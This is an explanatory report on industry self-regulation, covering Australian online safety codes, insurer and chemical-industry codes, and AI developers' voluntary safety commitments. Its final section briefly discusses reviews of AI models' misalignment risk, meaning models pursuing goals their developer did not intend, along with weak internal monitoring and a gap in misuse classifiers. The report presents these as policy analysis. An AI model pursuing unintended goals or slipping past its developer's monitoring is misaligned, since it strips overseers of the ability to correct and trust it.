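The *Online Safety Act 2021* lets industry associations write codes on harmful online material. The associations submitted eight codes in the first group, which dealt mainly with child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. In mid-2023 the regulator, eSafety, accepted five, including those for social media and app stores. It refused two, one for messaging, email, gaming and dating services and the other for websites, apps and online file storage, mainly because their commitments to detect and remove known child abuse material were too weak.

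eSafety then wrote its own standards for those services. It registered them in June 2024, and they took effect that December, about 18 months after the refusal. Most of the harm that eSafety was worried about could continue in the meantime, so refusing a code was costly. But industry could no longer assume that eSafety would accept whatever it submitted.

The draft of the eighth code, for search engines, became outdated while eSafety was considering it. Microsoft and Google announced that they were adding generative AI to their search engines, and the draft did not deal with the material that AI could produce. eSafety asked for a new draft and registered it in September 2023, roughly three months later. Industry revised this code much faster than eSafety wrote its two standards, though revising one code is an easier task.

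The standards cover some AI services directly, including those with a high risk of generating illegal material and platforms that distribute AI models. They have led at least two companies to change their services or terms. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services used AI to make fake naked images of real people, including Australian schoolchildren. The company withdrew the services from Australia by November. After eSafety raised concerns with Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, it changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps to reduce the risk of misuse.

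A second group of nine codes aims to keep children away from material that is mostly legal for adults. eSafety registered three on 27 June 2025 and six on 9 September, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* (2025). The codes cover pornography (including deepfakes), self-harm material and simulated gambling material (HSF Kramer, *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content*, 2025). Since March 2026 they have also applied to companion chatbots, AI systems designed to act as a friend or partner. Providers whose chatbots can produce such material must keep it from children, which can mean checking users' ages.

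In *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, the regulator eSafety promised enforcement action where there is "systemic non-compliance", so a company with an isolated failure can probably expect persuasion first.

In September 2025, the online game platform Roblox promised eSafety that it would stop adults from contacting children without a parent's consent. eSafety later tested the platform and found that adults could still send connection requests to young children without that consent. The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026) reported in August that Roblox had given a court-enforceable undertaking on the same subject. eSafety could escalate because it had itself tested whether Roblox kept its promise. There is no sign of comparable testing under the market research code.

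### Should industry write the first draft?

Companies quickly adapted the search engine code to a new technology, which is some evidence for the common argument that industries understand their own business best. Companies may also comply more readily with rules they helped write.

*Does digital co-regulation function in children's best interests?* sets out the opposing case. Its publisher, Reset.Tech Australia, campaigns for direct regulation of large platforms. The briefing's best evidence is a comparison with other countries. Under the first social media code, accounts had to be private by default only for children under 16, whereas the equivalent rules in Britain and Ireland covered everyone under 18. The Australian codes stopped services from broadcasting a child's live location but not from collecting it. Many of the companies involved already gave children stronger protection abroad,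 so they could have offered it in Australia.

The comparison is imperfect because the British and Irish rules covered children's data in general, while the Australian codes covered illegal material, and the briefing acknowledges that the privacy settings were only indirectly related to such material. The regulator also registered the code with the lower age limit, so industry was not solely responsible for that limit. Still, the companies had an obvious reason to choose the lower standard, and civil society groups had warned about it during drafting.

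The briefing gives a plausible reason why industry codes tend towards low standards. An association needs its members to agree, and a company will not accept a rule it cannot meet, so the least capable member has a lot of influence over the text. The regulator then has to accept or reject the whole code, and rejecting it because of one weak rule also delays all the good ones. The briefing suggests letting the regulator strike out weak provisions and keep the rest. This seems sensible, and would have been useful to eSafety in 2023.

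The public appears to side with the critics. In a YouGov poll of 1,508 Australians in December 2022, 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes, while 73% wanted eSafety to write the online safety codes. For a children's privacy code, 76% preferred the Information Commissioner as the author, and Parliament later gave the Commissioner that job. However, the poll measured trust, and most respondents had probably never read a code.

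### The move to a digital duty of care

Australia is now preparing to replace the online safety codes. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) reports that an independent review of the *Online Safety Act 2021* found the codes and standards had brought important protections but were "no longer sufficient". The review saw moving beyond a "burdensome and complicated co-regulatory code-making framework" as one benefit of reform. It preferred a general duty on services to prevent foreseeable harm. Such a duty covers a new feature from the day a company launches it, whereas codes list particular obligations and have to be updated as new products appear.

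Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. ABC News reported in *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) that it covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media. Smalley (2026) reported in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that companies will have to carry out written risk assessments every year and identify major design changes that create new harms.

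The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million. To get the bill through the Senate, it accepted an amendment from the Greens, a minor party, that raised the maximum to 5% of a company's global revenue. For a company with A$100 billion in revenue, the maximum would be A$5 billion.

The September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), set the repeal of the existing codes and standards for 12 months after the bill became law. If the final Act kept that timetable, they will end in late 2027. Codes may not disappear altogether, because the review also recommended powers to make codes that help companies comply with the duty of care. These would explain the law, much as today's privacy codes do. The review did not want them to become "safe harbours", so a company could follow a code and still breach the duty.

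Some large companies prefer a general duty to codes. At a discussion in July, eSafety proposed making a voluntary code on online hate mandatory until the digital duty of care was ready. YouTube's representatives there supported a general duty enforced by a regulator, according to *Australian online hate code pitched as bridge to digital duty of care* (Maguire, 2026). Part of the appeal may be that a general duty leaves a company more freedom to decide how to comply.

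It also leaves companies less certain about what they must do. The US ambassador, David Brat, objected that "vaguely defined" harms and such large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The Office of Impact Analysis page records a similar concern from the Australian department, that even low-risk services might moderate content more strictly than intended. The department plans to address this through guidance. That guidance will have to explain much of what codes explain now, and the regulator will have to write it with less help from industry.

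The new system may not last either, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. The industry codes could be gone by then, and unless Parliament restored them, repeal would leave online services with neither the codes nor the duty.

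## Conflicts of interest when an industry enforces its own code

A trade association that catches a member breaking its code has to decide whether to punish a company that pays its fees and may have a seat on its board. Credit bureaus face a similar conflict because the lenders they audit are also their customers. Such conflicts make weak enforcement likely, but not certain. In the United States, chemical companies that promised to police themselves cut pollution no faster than other chemical companies, but nuclear power companies seem to have policed one another well.

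### Why an association might be too lenient, or too harsh

Members' fees usually pay for monitoring, and members often elect the board that sets the budget. If members dislike an investigation, they can give the investigators less money the following year instead of overruling it. The board may also choose the outsiders who check the scheme, as ADIA's board does for the market research code.

Members also control most of the information about breaches. An association that relies on companies to report their own breaches learns most from the honest ones, so a company that looks for breaches and reports them can appear worse than one that never checks.

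A large member has leverage over the association that a small member lacks, because it can threaten to leave. If it left, the association would lose that member's fees and represent less of the industry, and the code would cover fewer customers.

Publicity creates another conflict. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. This gives companies a reason to set up a scheme, but also a reason to keep its findings quiet. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. An association set up to repair a bad reputation will be reluctant to publicise new scandals.

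Competition between members can make enforcement too harsh. A board member might push for a rival's expulsion to win its clients, or use the investigation to learn about its business. This is one reason competition law restricts what associations can do. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that American antitrust rules often limit the penalties companies can impose on one another. An association could easily be lenient with its largest member and harsh with a small competitor at the same time.

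### A worked example

The following example is an illustration. Apart from the A$3.3 million penalty, all the figures are invented.

Suppose a market research company can gain *g* = A$200,000 by selling survey answers to marketers. The probability of detection is *p*, and the sanction costs the company *S*. If the company cares only about money, the threat deters it when the expected cost of the sanction is greater than the gain:

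*pS* > *g*

In this hypothetical example, expulsion from the association would cost the company A$1 million in lost contracts. The statutory penalty is the current maximum for a non-serious interference with privacy.

| Sanction | Cost to the company (*S*) | Expected cost if *p* is 10% | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | A$1 million | A$100,000 | More than 20% |
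| Statutory penalty | A$3.3 million | A$330,000 | More than about 6% |

With a 10% chance of detection, the statutory penalty deters the company but expulsion does not. The penalty's advantage depends on the regulator finding the breach and the court imposing a large amount. If the court ordered only A$1 million, the penalty would deter no better than expulsion.

The example so far assumes the association expels every offender it catches. Suppose the company is a large member that pays A$80,000 a year in fees, and that news of its expulsion would cost the other members A$150,000 in lost business. The association expects to gain A$100,000 from expelling it, because clients will trust the code more and other members will behave better. That is less than the A$230,000 expulsion would cost, so the association has a reason to give the company a private warning instead.

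A small member might pay A$5,000 in fees, and its expulsion might cause A$30,000 of lost business. The association would be better off financially if it expelled the member.

Large members can work this out too. If they expect the association to expel them in only one of every five cases it detects, the expected cost of the breach falls to A$20,000 (10% × 20% × A$1 million), a tenth of what the company gains.

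A regulator loses no membership fees when it punishes a company. But an association with good access to its members may detect more breaches than a busy regulator. Deterrence should therefore be strongest if the association finds the breaches and the regulator punishes them, although members may tell the association less if they expect it to pass everything on to the regulator.

Real companies are not motivated only by money. King and Lenox describe three other ways an association might change behaviour without formal penalties: embarrassing poor performers in front of their peers, spreading new values, and teaching members better methods. They then tested whether these were enough.

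### The chemical industry's velvet glove

The main American chemical association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year. The chief executive signed the assessment, and nobody outside the company had to verify it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but when King and Lenox wrote their paper it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

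King and Lenox could measure the results because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They studied 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of these companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

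Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. So were large companies and those with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Members did not improve faster than non-members after the programme began, and in two of the paper's statistical models they improved more slowly. The difference was not statistically significant in models that compared each company or facility with itself over time, but those models relied only on data from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

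The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members.

The study attributes two problems to the lack of sanctions. Polluters could join to hide behind the association's good name (adverse selection), and members could adopt the programme on paper without making much effort (moral hazard). This explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare the programme with a similar one that had sanctions. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The emissions data could not show whether members had become better at preventing accidents or protecting workers.

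*Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian report on Responsible Care, identified the programme's collective action problems and argued for giving outside parties a role. The programme later moved in that direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry replied to criticism from Lenox by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The results for 1987 to 1996 do not measure how well the revised programme works.

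### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how safety standards and management changed afterwards, and considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' dependence on one another, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

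The institute assesses plants itself. It also holds an annual conference for the industry's senior executives, where chief executives see a ranking of the companies from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plants rank last must face peers whose businesses those plants endanger.

Companies knew that ignoring the institute could bring government action as well as embarrassment. By the time King and Lenox were writing, the institute had twice shown its findings to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then make its own inspection. In one of those cases the regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", ordered a shutdown.

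Rees studied a single industry in depth, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the institute. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

The nuclear industry also had advantages that most industries lack. It had far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and because regulation limited competition between them, each had less to gain if another was punished. The chemical companies also shared a reputation, but this did not produce better results. A shared reputation seems to help only when members can find out who is endangering it and someone is willing to act.

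### Later research on sanctions and promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with a poor compliance history were less likely to follow through, although they are the ones a regulator most wants to reform.

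Short and Toffel also found that promises worked better when companies made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. Simple deterrence theory does not predict this. One explanation is that a company under threat may make a promise only to make the threat go away. An industry that volunteers for a code is therefore likely to comply better than one that writes it to avoid legislation, even if the codes are identical. But Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement.

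Customers can supply some of the pressure instead. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that were certified to international management standards. How well the companies complied depended partly on whether their customers checked and whether the companies expected those customers to punish violations. ADIA's Trust Mark could work the same way if clients asked for evidence as well as the seal.

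King later argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, along with clear and impartial checks. The more successful schemes often use third parties for these checks.

Peer enforcement is therefore most likely to work when an industry has few companies, they share a reputation, someone can inspect them, and a regulator is ready to act. Of these conditions, inspection is the most in doubt under the market research code.

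### The insurers' Code Governance Committee

Australian insurers have tried to deal with these conflicts by paying for a watchdog they do not run. Their General Insurance Code of Practice, which is separate from the privacy code they gave up in 2006, covers matters such as claims, complaints and customers in financial hardship. No statute makes the current version binding.

The General Insurance Code Governance Committee enforces the general insurance code. A separate legal body, the Code Governance Association, appoints the committee's members, who are an independent chair, a consumer representative and an insurance representative (Insurance Business' *Former commercial insurer vice president joins code of practice governance committee*). The Insurance Council and AFCA, the financial ombudsman, jointly nominated Heather Loewenthal, who became chair on 1 July 2026, according to (Re)in Asia's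 *Heather Loewenthal named independent chair of general insurance code committee* (2026).

Under the current code, the committee can order an insurer to correct a problem, pay for an audit, compensate a customer for direct financial loss or publish details of a breach. For a significant breach, it can also require a "community benefit payment" of up to A$100,000 to a charity or similar cause.

The committee publishes far more about compliance than ADIA does. Insurance News' *Insurers scolded as claims handling breaches soar* reports that the committee recorded 70,325 breaches in 2024–25, up from 58,385 the year before. Of the 2024–25 breaches, 41,140 concerned claims handling. Insurers committed 18,350 breaches of the rule requiring an update every 20 business days.

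These numbers are a poor measure of how insurers behave, because they depend on what insurers notice and report. One insurer discovered that it had over-reported by 9,009 breaches, so the committee had to revise the previous year's total. Significant breaches barely changed, falling from 115 to 114, according to Insurance News' *Breach breakdown*. Some of the overall increase may therefore come from better reporting or minor delays.

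The committee's work has helped some customers. In 2024–25 it carried out 14 audits of how insurers fixed breaches, and insurers returned A$2.9 million to 13,528 people, or a little over A$200 each on average. It also sanctioned two insurers, whose community benefit payments totalled A$130,000 (*CGC highlights significant industry improvements and regulatory action in 2024-25*, 2025). Two sanctions are few compared with 114 significant breaches, but investigations can take more than a year and most breaches may not deserve a sanction.

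The committee does not seem to avoid large companies. In June 2024 it publicly sanctioned Allianz, a major insurer, over claims from the 2022 floods in New South Wales and Queensland. The committee's *Allianz Australia Insurance Limited sanctioned for non-compliance* (2024) reports that Allianz reviewed 47 claims during the investigation and found inconsistencies in five that it had refused. Allianz then accepted claims it had rejected.

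AIG Australia's case shows that a clean audit may soon be out of date. In 2022 the company found that it was not handling complaints on time. It changed its procedures, and an independent review confirmed the changes. Key parts of the new process then stopped, and AIG did not identify and report this until late 2024. Hundreds of customers had not received information such as their right to go to AFCA. *Insurer sanctioned for repeated failures to tell customers about their rights* reports that the committee ordered another independent audit, a payment of A$30,000 and a notice on AIG's website.

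Another insurer had to pay the maximum A$100,000 for failures that affected 35 customers, including 22 caught up in severe weather. It was only the second financial sanction the committee had imposed, according to Insurance News' *Insurer handed $100,000 penalty over code breach*. The committee did not name the company, and consumer groups and brokers objected. The committee replied in *Code committee defends anonymity for breach insurer* that naming was its strongest sanction but not always appropriate, and that this insurer's response to its breaches had been exemplary.

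It is reasonable to argue for treating insurers more leniently when they admit breaches, because more of them may then do so, which raises the chance of detection. AIG paid much less but had let the same problem return, and the committee named the company. The difference in treatment fits the enforcement pyramid.

If an insurer that breaches the code is not named, its only penalty is the payment, and A$100,000 is little for a large insurer. In the worked example, a company that gained A$200,000 from a breach would still profit even if the committee caught it every time. Customers also cannot avoid the insurer if they do not know which one it is.

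The life insurers' equivalent, the Life Insurance Code Compliance Committee, has taken the same approach to a privacy breach. In March 2026 it announced that it had sanctioned an unnamed insurer for collecting medical information without valid consent. The insurer had done this for four years, affecting 2,171 applications. An industry committee can evidently detect and punish privacy breaches under a general service code, but the people affected may not be able to tell from the announcement that it concerns them.

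### Safeguards, and an attempt to loosen them

In June 2026 the Insurance Council published a redraft of the code and a draft *Code Governance Committee Charter* (2026). Eleven consumer organisations objected in a submission written by the Financial Rights Legal Centre, *Consultation on a Redrafted General Insurance Code of Practice* (2026). By their count, the redraft weakens or removes 65 of the current code's 235 clauses. They are campaigners, and some of those changes are minor, but the draft charter supports several of their most serious complaints. It also shows how an industry can weaken a watchdog without taking over its seats.

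The chair and the consumer representative form an independent majority on the committee and can outvote the insurance representative, because the committee decides by simple majority. The draft keeps this arrangement. But if an insurer or the Insurance Council presents evidence of what the council intended when it wrote a rule, the committee must reach an interpretation that "gives effect to that intent". The independent majority is a much weaker safeguard if the industry can determine what the rules mean. The draft also requires all three members, or their substitutes, to attend meetings, so an insurance representative who stayed away and nominated no substitute could apparently stop the committee from deciding anything.

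If a code fixes each member's levy by formula several years ahead, members cannot cut the budget after an unwelcome decision. Under the draft charter, insurers will pay through "the budgeting and invoicing process", with no guaranteed amount. Consumer representatives currently help approve the budget through the Code Governance Association. Financial Rights understood that the Insurance Council planned to abolish the association, and wanted a guarantee that consumers would keep that role. In its guidance, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial services regulator, expects a code's monitor to be independent of the industry and to have adequate resources.

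The draft charter lets the heads of the Insurance Council and AFCA jointly appoint someone to examine complaints about the committee, so neither can choose a friendly reviewer alone. But for regular reviews of the committee's effectiveness, it says only that the committee will cooperate with the Insurance Council. The council would therefore have a large part in assessing the committee that judges its members.

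The committee would still publish an annual report with industry-wide figures. It could order an insurer to publish a significant breach, but its other published decisions would have to leave out the insurer's name. Its members could make public statements only in the annual report or as part of their official duties. These rules are less restrictive than those that applied to ADIA's privacy committee in 2014.

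**Recourse to a regulator.** The committee must report significant breaches and serious misconduct to ASIC, so a regulator backs the scheme, somewhat as one backs the nuclear institute. But the draft would also make the committee drop a case if the insurer notified it that a regulator had received a report about the conduct, even if the regulator took no further action. An insurer could therefore end an investigation by reporting itself. Financial Rights argued that the committee could then never sanction anything serious. That may be slightly exaggerated, because some breaches of the code might never reach a regulator, but the clause would remove many of the most important cases.

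A customer who disagreed with the committee's decision could not appeal to ASIC under the charter. The customer could complain only that the committee had broken its own rules, and the outside reviewer could only recommend a remedy. The insurers' old privacy code was better in this respect because it allowed appeals to the Commissioner.

The draft would double the maximum community benefit payment to A$200,000 and index it to inflation. It would also remove the committee's power to order compensation for individual customers. Neither change would make breaches more likely to be detected. Insurers would have 30 days to report a significant breach, up from 10.

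The redraft's largest improvement is that it would make most of the code part of customers' insurance contracts, so they could sue an insurer for breaking it without relying on the committee. The exceptions are the general principles and the section on enforcement, according to *What the redrafted General Insurance Code of Practice means for insurers* (Printant and San Gil, 2026). A customer could therefore sue over a late claim decision, but apparently not over an insurer's refusal to cooperate with the committee. Few people will go to court over a missed update, so the committee would still have to deal with small failures that affect thousands of customers.

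*Insurers face legally binding Code obligations for first time* (Libatique, 2026) reports that the Insurance Council submitted a revised code to ASIC in October that still includes contractual enforcement. The council may have changed some of the clauses that consumer groups criticised. *ASIC opens consultation on General Insurance Code before approval decision* (Recamara, 2026) reports that ASIC is taking comments until 23 December before deciding whether to approve the code. Insurers plan a 24-month transition, so even with quick approval, customers probably couldn't enforce the code until 2029.

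## What AI developers have promised and how far they have kept it

Frontier AI developers have made four major sets of joint safety promises since 2023 but have not created an independent committee to enforce them, as Australian insurers have for their voluntary code. Many developers have also published safety frameworks, which they can rewrite at any time.

### Four rounds of promises

The first round came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what they promised:

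- to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons
- to share information about risks with governments and one another
- to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images
- to publish what their models can and cannot do
- to research risks to society
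- to use AI on problems such as climate change

Read literally, the commitments did not cover the products that people were already using. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best.

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. The frameworks were due in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from Europe, the Middle East and Asia as well as the United States, including Mistral AI, G42, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The British government later added more names to its page, *Frontier AI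 Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the total at 20.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the audits will be both internal and external. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The government is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

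Six weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a version from the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies, without explanation.

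*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had just signed the American accord, so they evidently do not object to voluntary promises in general.

### Why the promises are weak obligations

Many of the promises are too vague for anyone to say whether a company has broken them. In 2023, for example, the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria to score such promises, and the two scorers still disagreed on 117 of 480 initial scores.

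The wording in Paris was little better. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove models' safeguards, and "recognize the importance" of good internal governance. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in a way consistent with existing practices. A company that has never allowed outside evaluation could argue that this last condition lets it continue to refuse.

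The Paris Call contains firmer promises. Developers commit to building mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, but they set no deadline. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which means little in a country without such standards. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

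Even the wording of the Paris Call is unsettled. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), includes verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version does not. This may be only because different drafts went online on the same evening, but a court could not enforce a code without knowing which text the companies had agreed to.

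Also, no outside body judges whether developers keep their promises, and they face no penalty for breaking them. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four large developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to provide access by late April 2024. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the responsible department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

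### Rewriting a safety framework

A company can also change its own framework. AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic because version 3 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

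This was a major change, because a promise to stop is the part of a framework most likely to cost a developer money. Under the Seoul commitments, Anthropic had also promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks it could not mitigate. Whether the new policy is consistent with that promise depends on what counts as mitigation, which Anthropic is largely free to decide.

Anthropic has since made smaller changes. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revisions to two thresholds, the capability levels at which the policy treats a model as more dangerous. One concerns AI that automates AI research, and the other concerns help with developing new biological and chemical weapons. The company also changed how it reviews and redacts its risk reports.

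Early thresholds were bound to need correcting as researchers learned more about the models, and a revision does not necessarily weaken them. Anthropic also deserves credit for listing its changes publicly. But it did not need anyone's permission to make them, whereas an Australian trade association needs the Commissioner's approval to change its registered privacy code.

### How many promises the companies kept

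The most detailed study of compliance is by Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two of them scored every company independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

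The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Results varied even more between promises:

| Promise | Companies that showed they had kept it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 100% |
| Join a forum or other mechanism for sharing information | 100% |
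| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Use a forum that shares information on risks | 44% |
| Share information with government | 13% |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0% |

Companies were best at keeping promises that required little of them. Announcing what a model can do is also good advertising, and every signatory met the indicator on joining a forum by joining the same government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to give a US government institute access to their models.

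The highest average for any commitment, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is misleading because half of the companies did not make models that generate either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, with eleven scoring zero. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its other results. Three companies scored two points out of three, so an average of 22.9% would require full marks from at least one of the remaining two, and no company got full marks.

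These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A developer with good security might publish nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, since companies might have done the same things without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to establish whether it made a difference.

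The scores are also nearly two years old, so they don't reflect the safety frameworks that companies published for the February 2025 deadline. Newer evidence is much more detailed but covers fewer companies.

### What an outside reviewer can confirm

Much of this evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR began in February 2026 (*METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

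METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its 186-page August report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably "low", mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

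This review was a useful check on the company's reasoning. The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders would assume.

However, the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

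The same risk report shows why completeness matters. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months (*ai.rud.is' Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A reviewer who had only Anthropic's documents could hardly have found the gap, because Anthropic did not know about it.

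METR got much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. METR did at least have the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the redactions mattered to its findings.

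The extra access also led to a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish that opinion but could not make Anthropic act on it.

Reviewers have some influence. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report, and expected the company to revise the report's public version.

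Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. This is a conflict of interest, though METR's criticism of the August report suggests it is willing to publish unwelcome findings.

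Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Embedded evaluators could find problems that no report mentions. But unlike a bank, Anthropic could remove them, and doing so would break only its own promise.

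### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest equivalent to ADIA, the market researchers' association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit industry association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice and gives members a way to share information about risks.

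The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have any power to discipline a member for breaking its safety promises, and there seems to be no public case of it trying to. Expulsion would probably be a weak threat. ADIA's members may need its Trust Mark to win clients, but few people are likely to choose a chatbot because its maker belongs to the forum. The forum also has so few members that expelling one would damage it.

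Its six members do have the six best records in the study by Wang and colleagues. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, by contrast, attracted companies that polluted more than expected.

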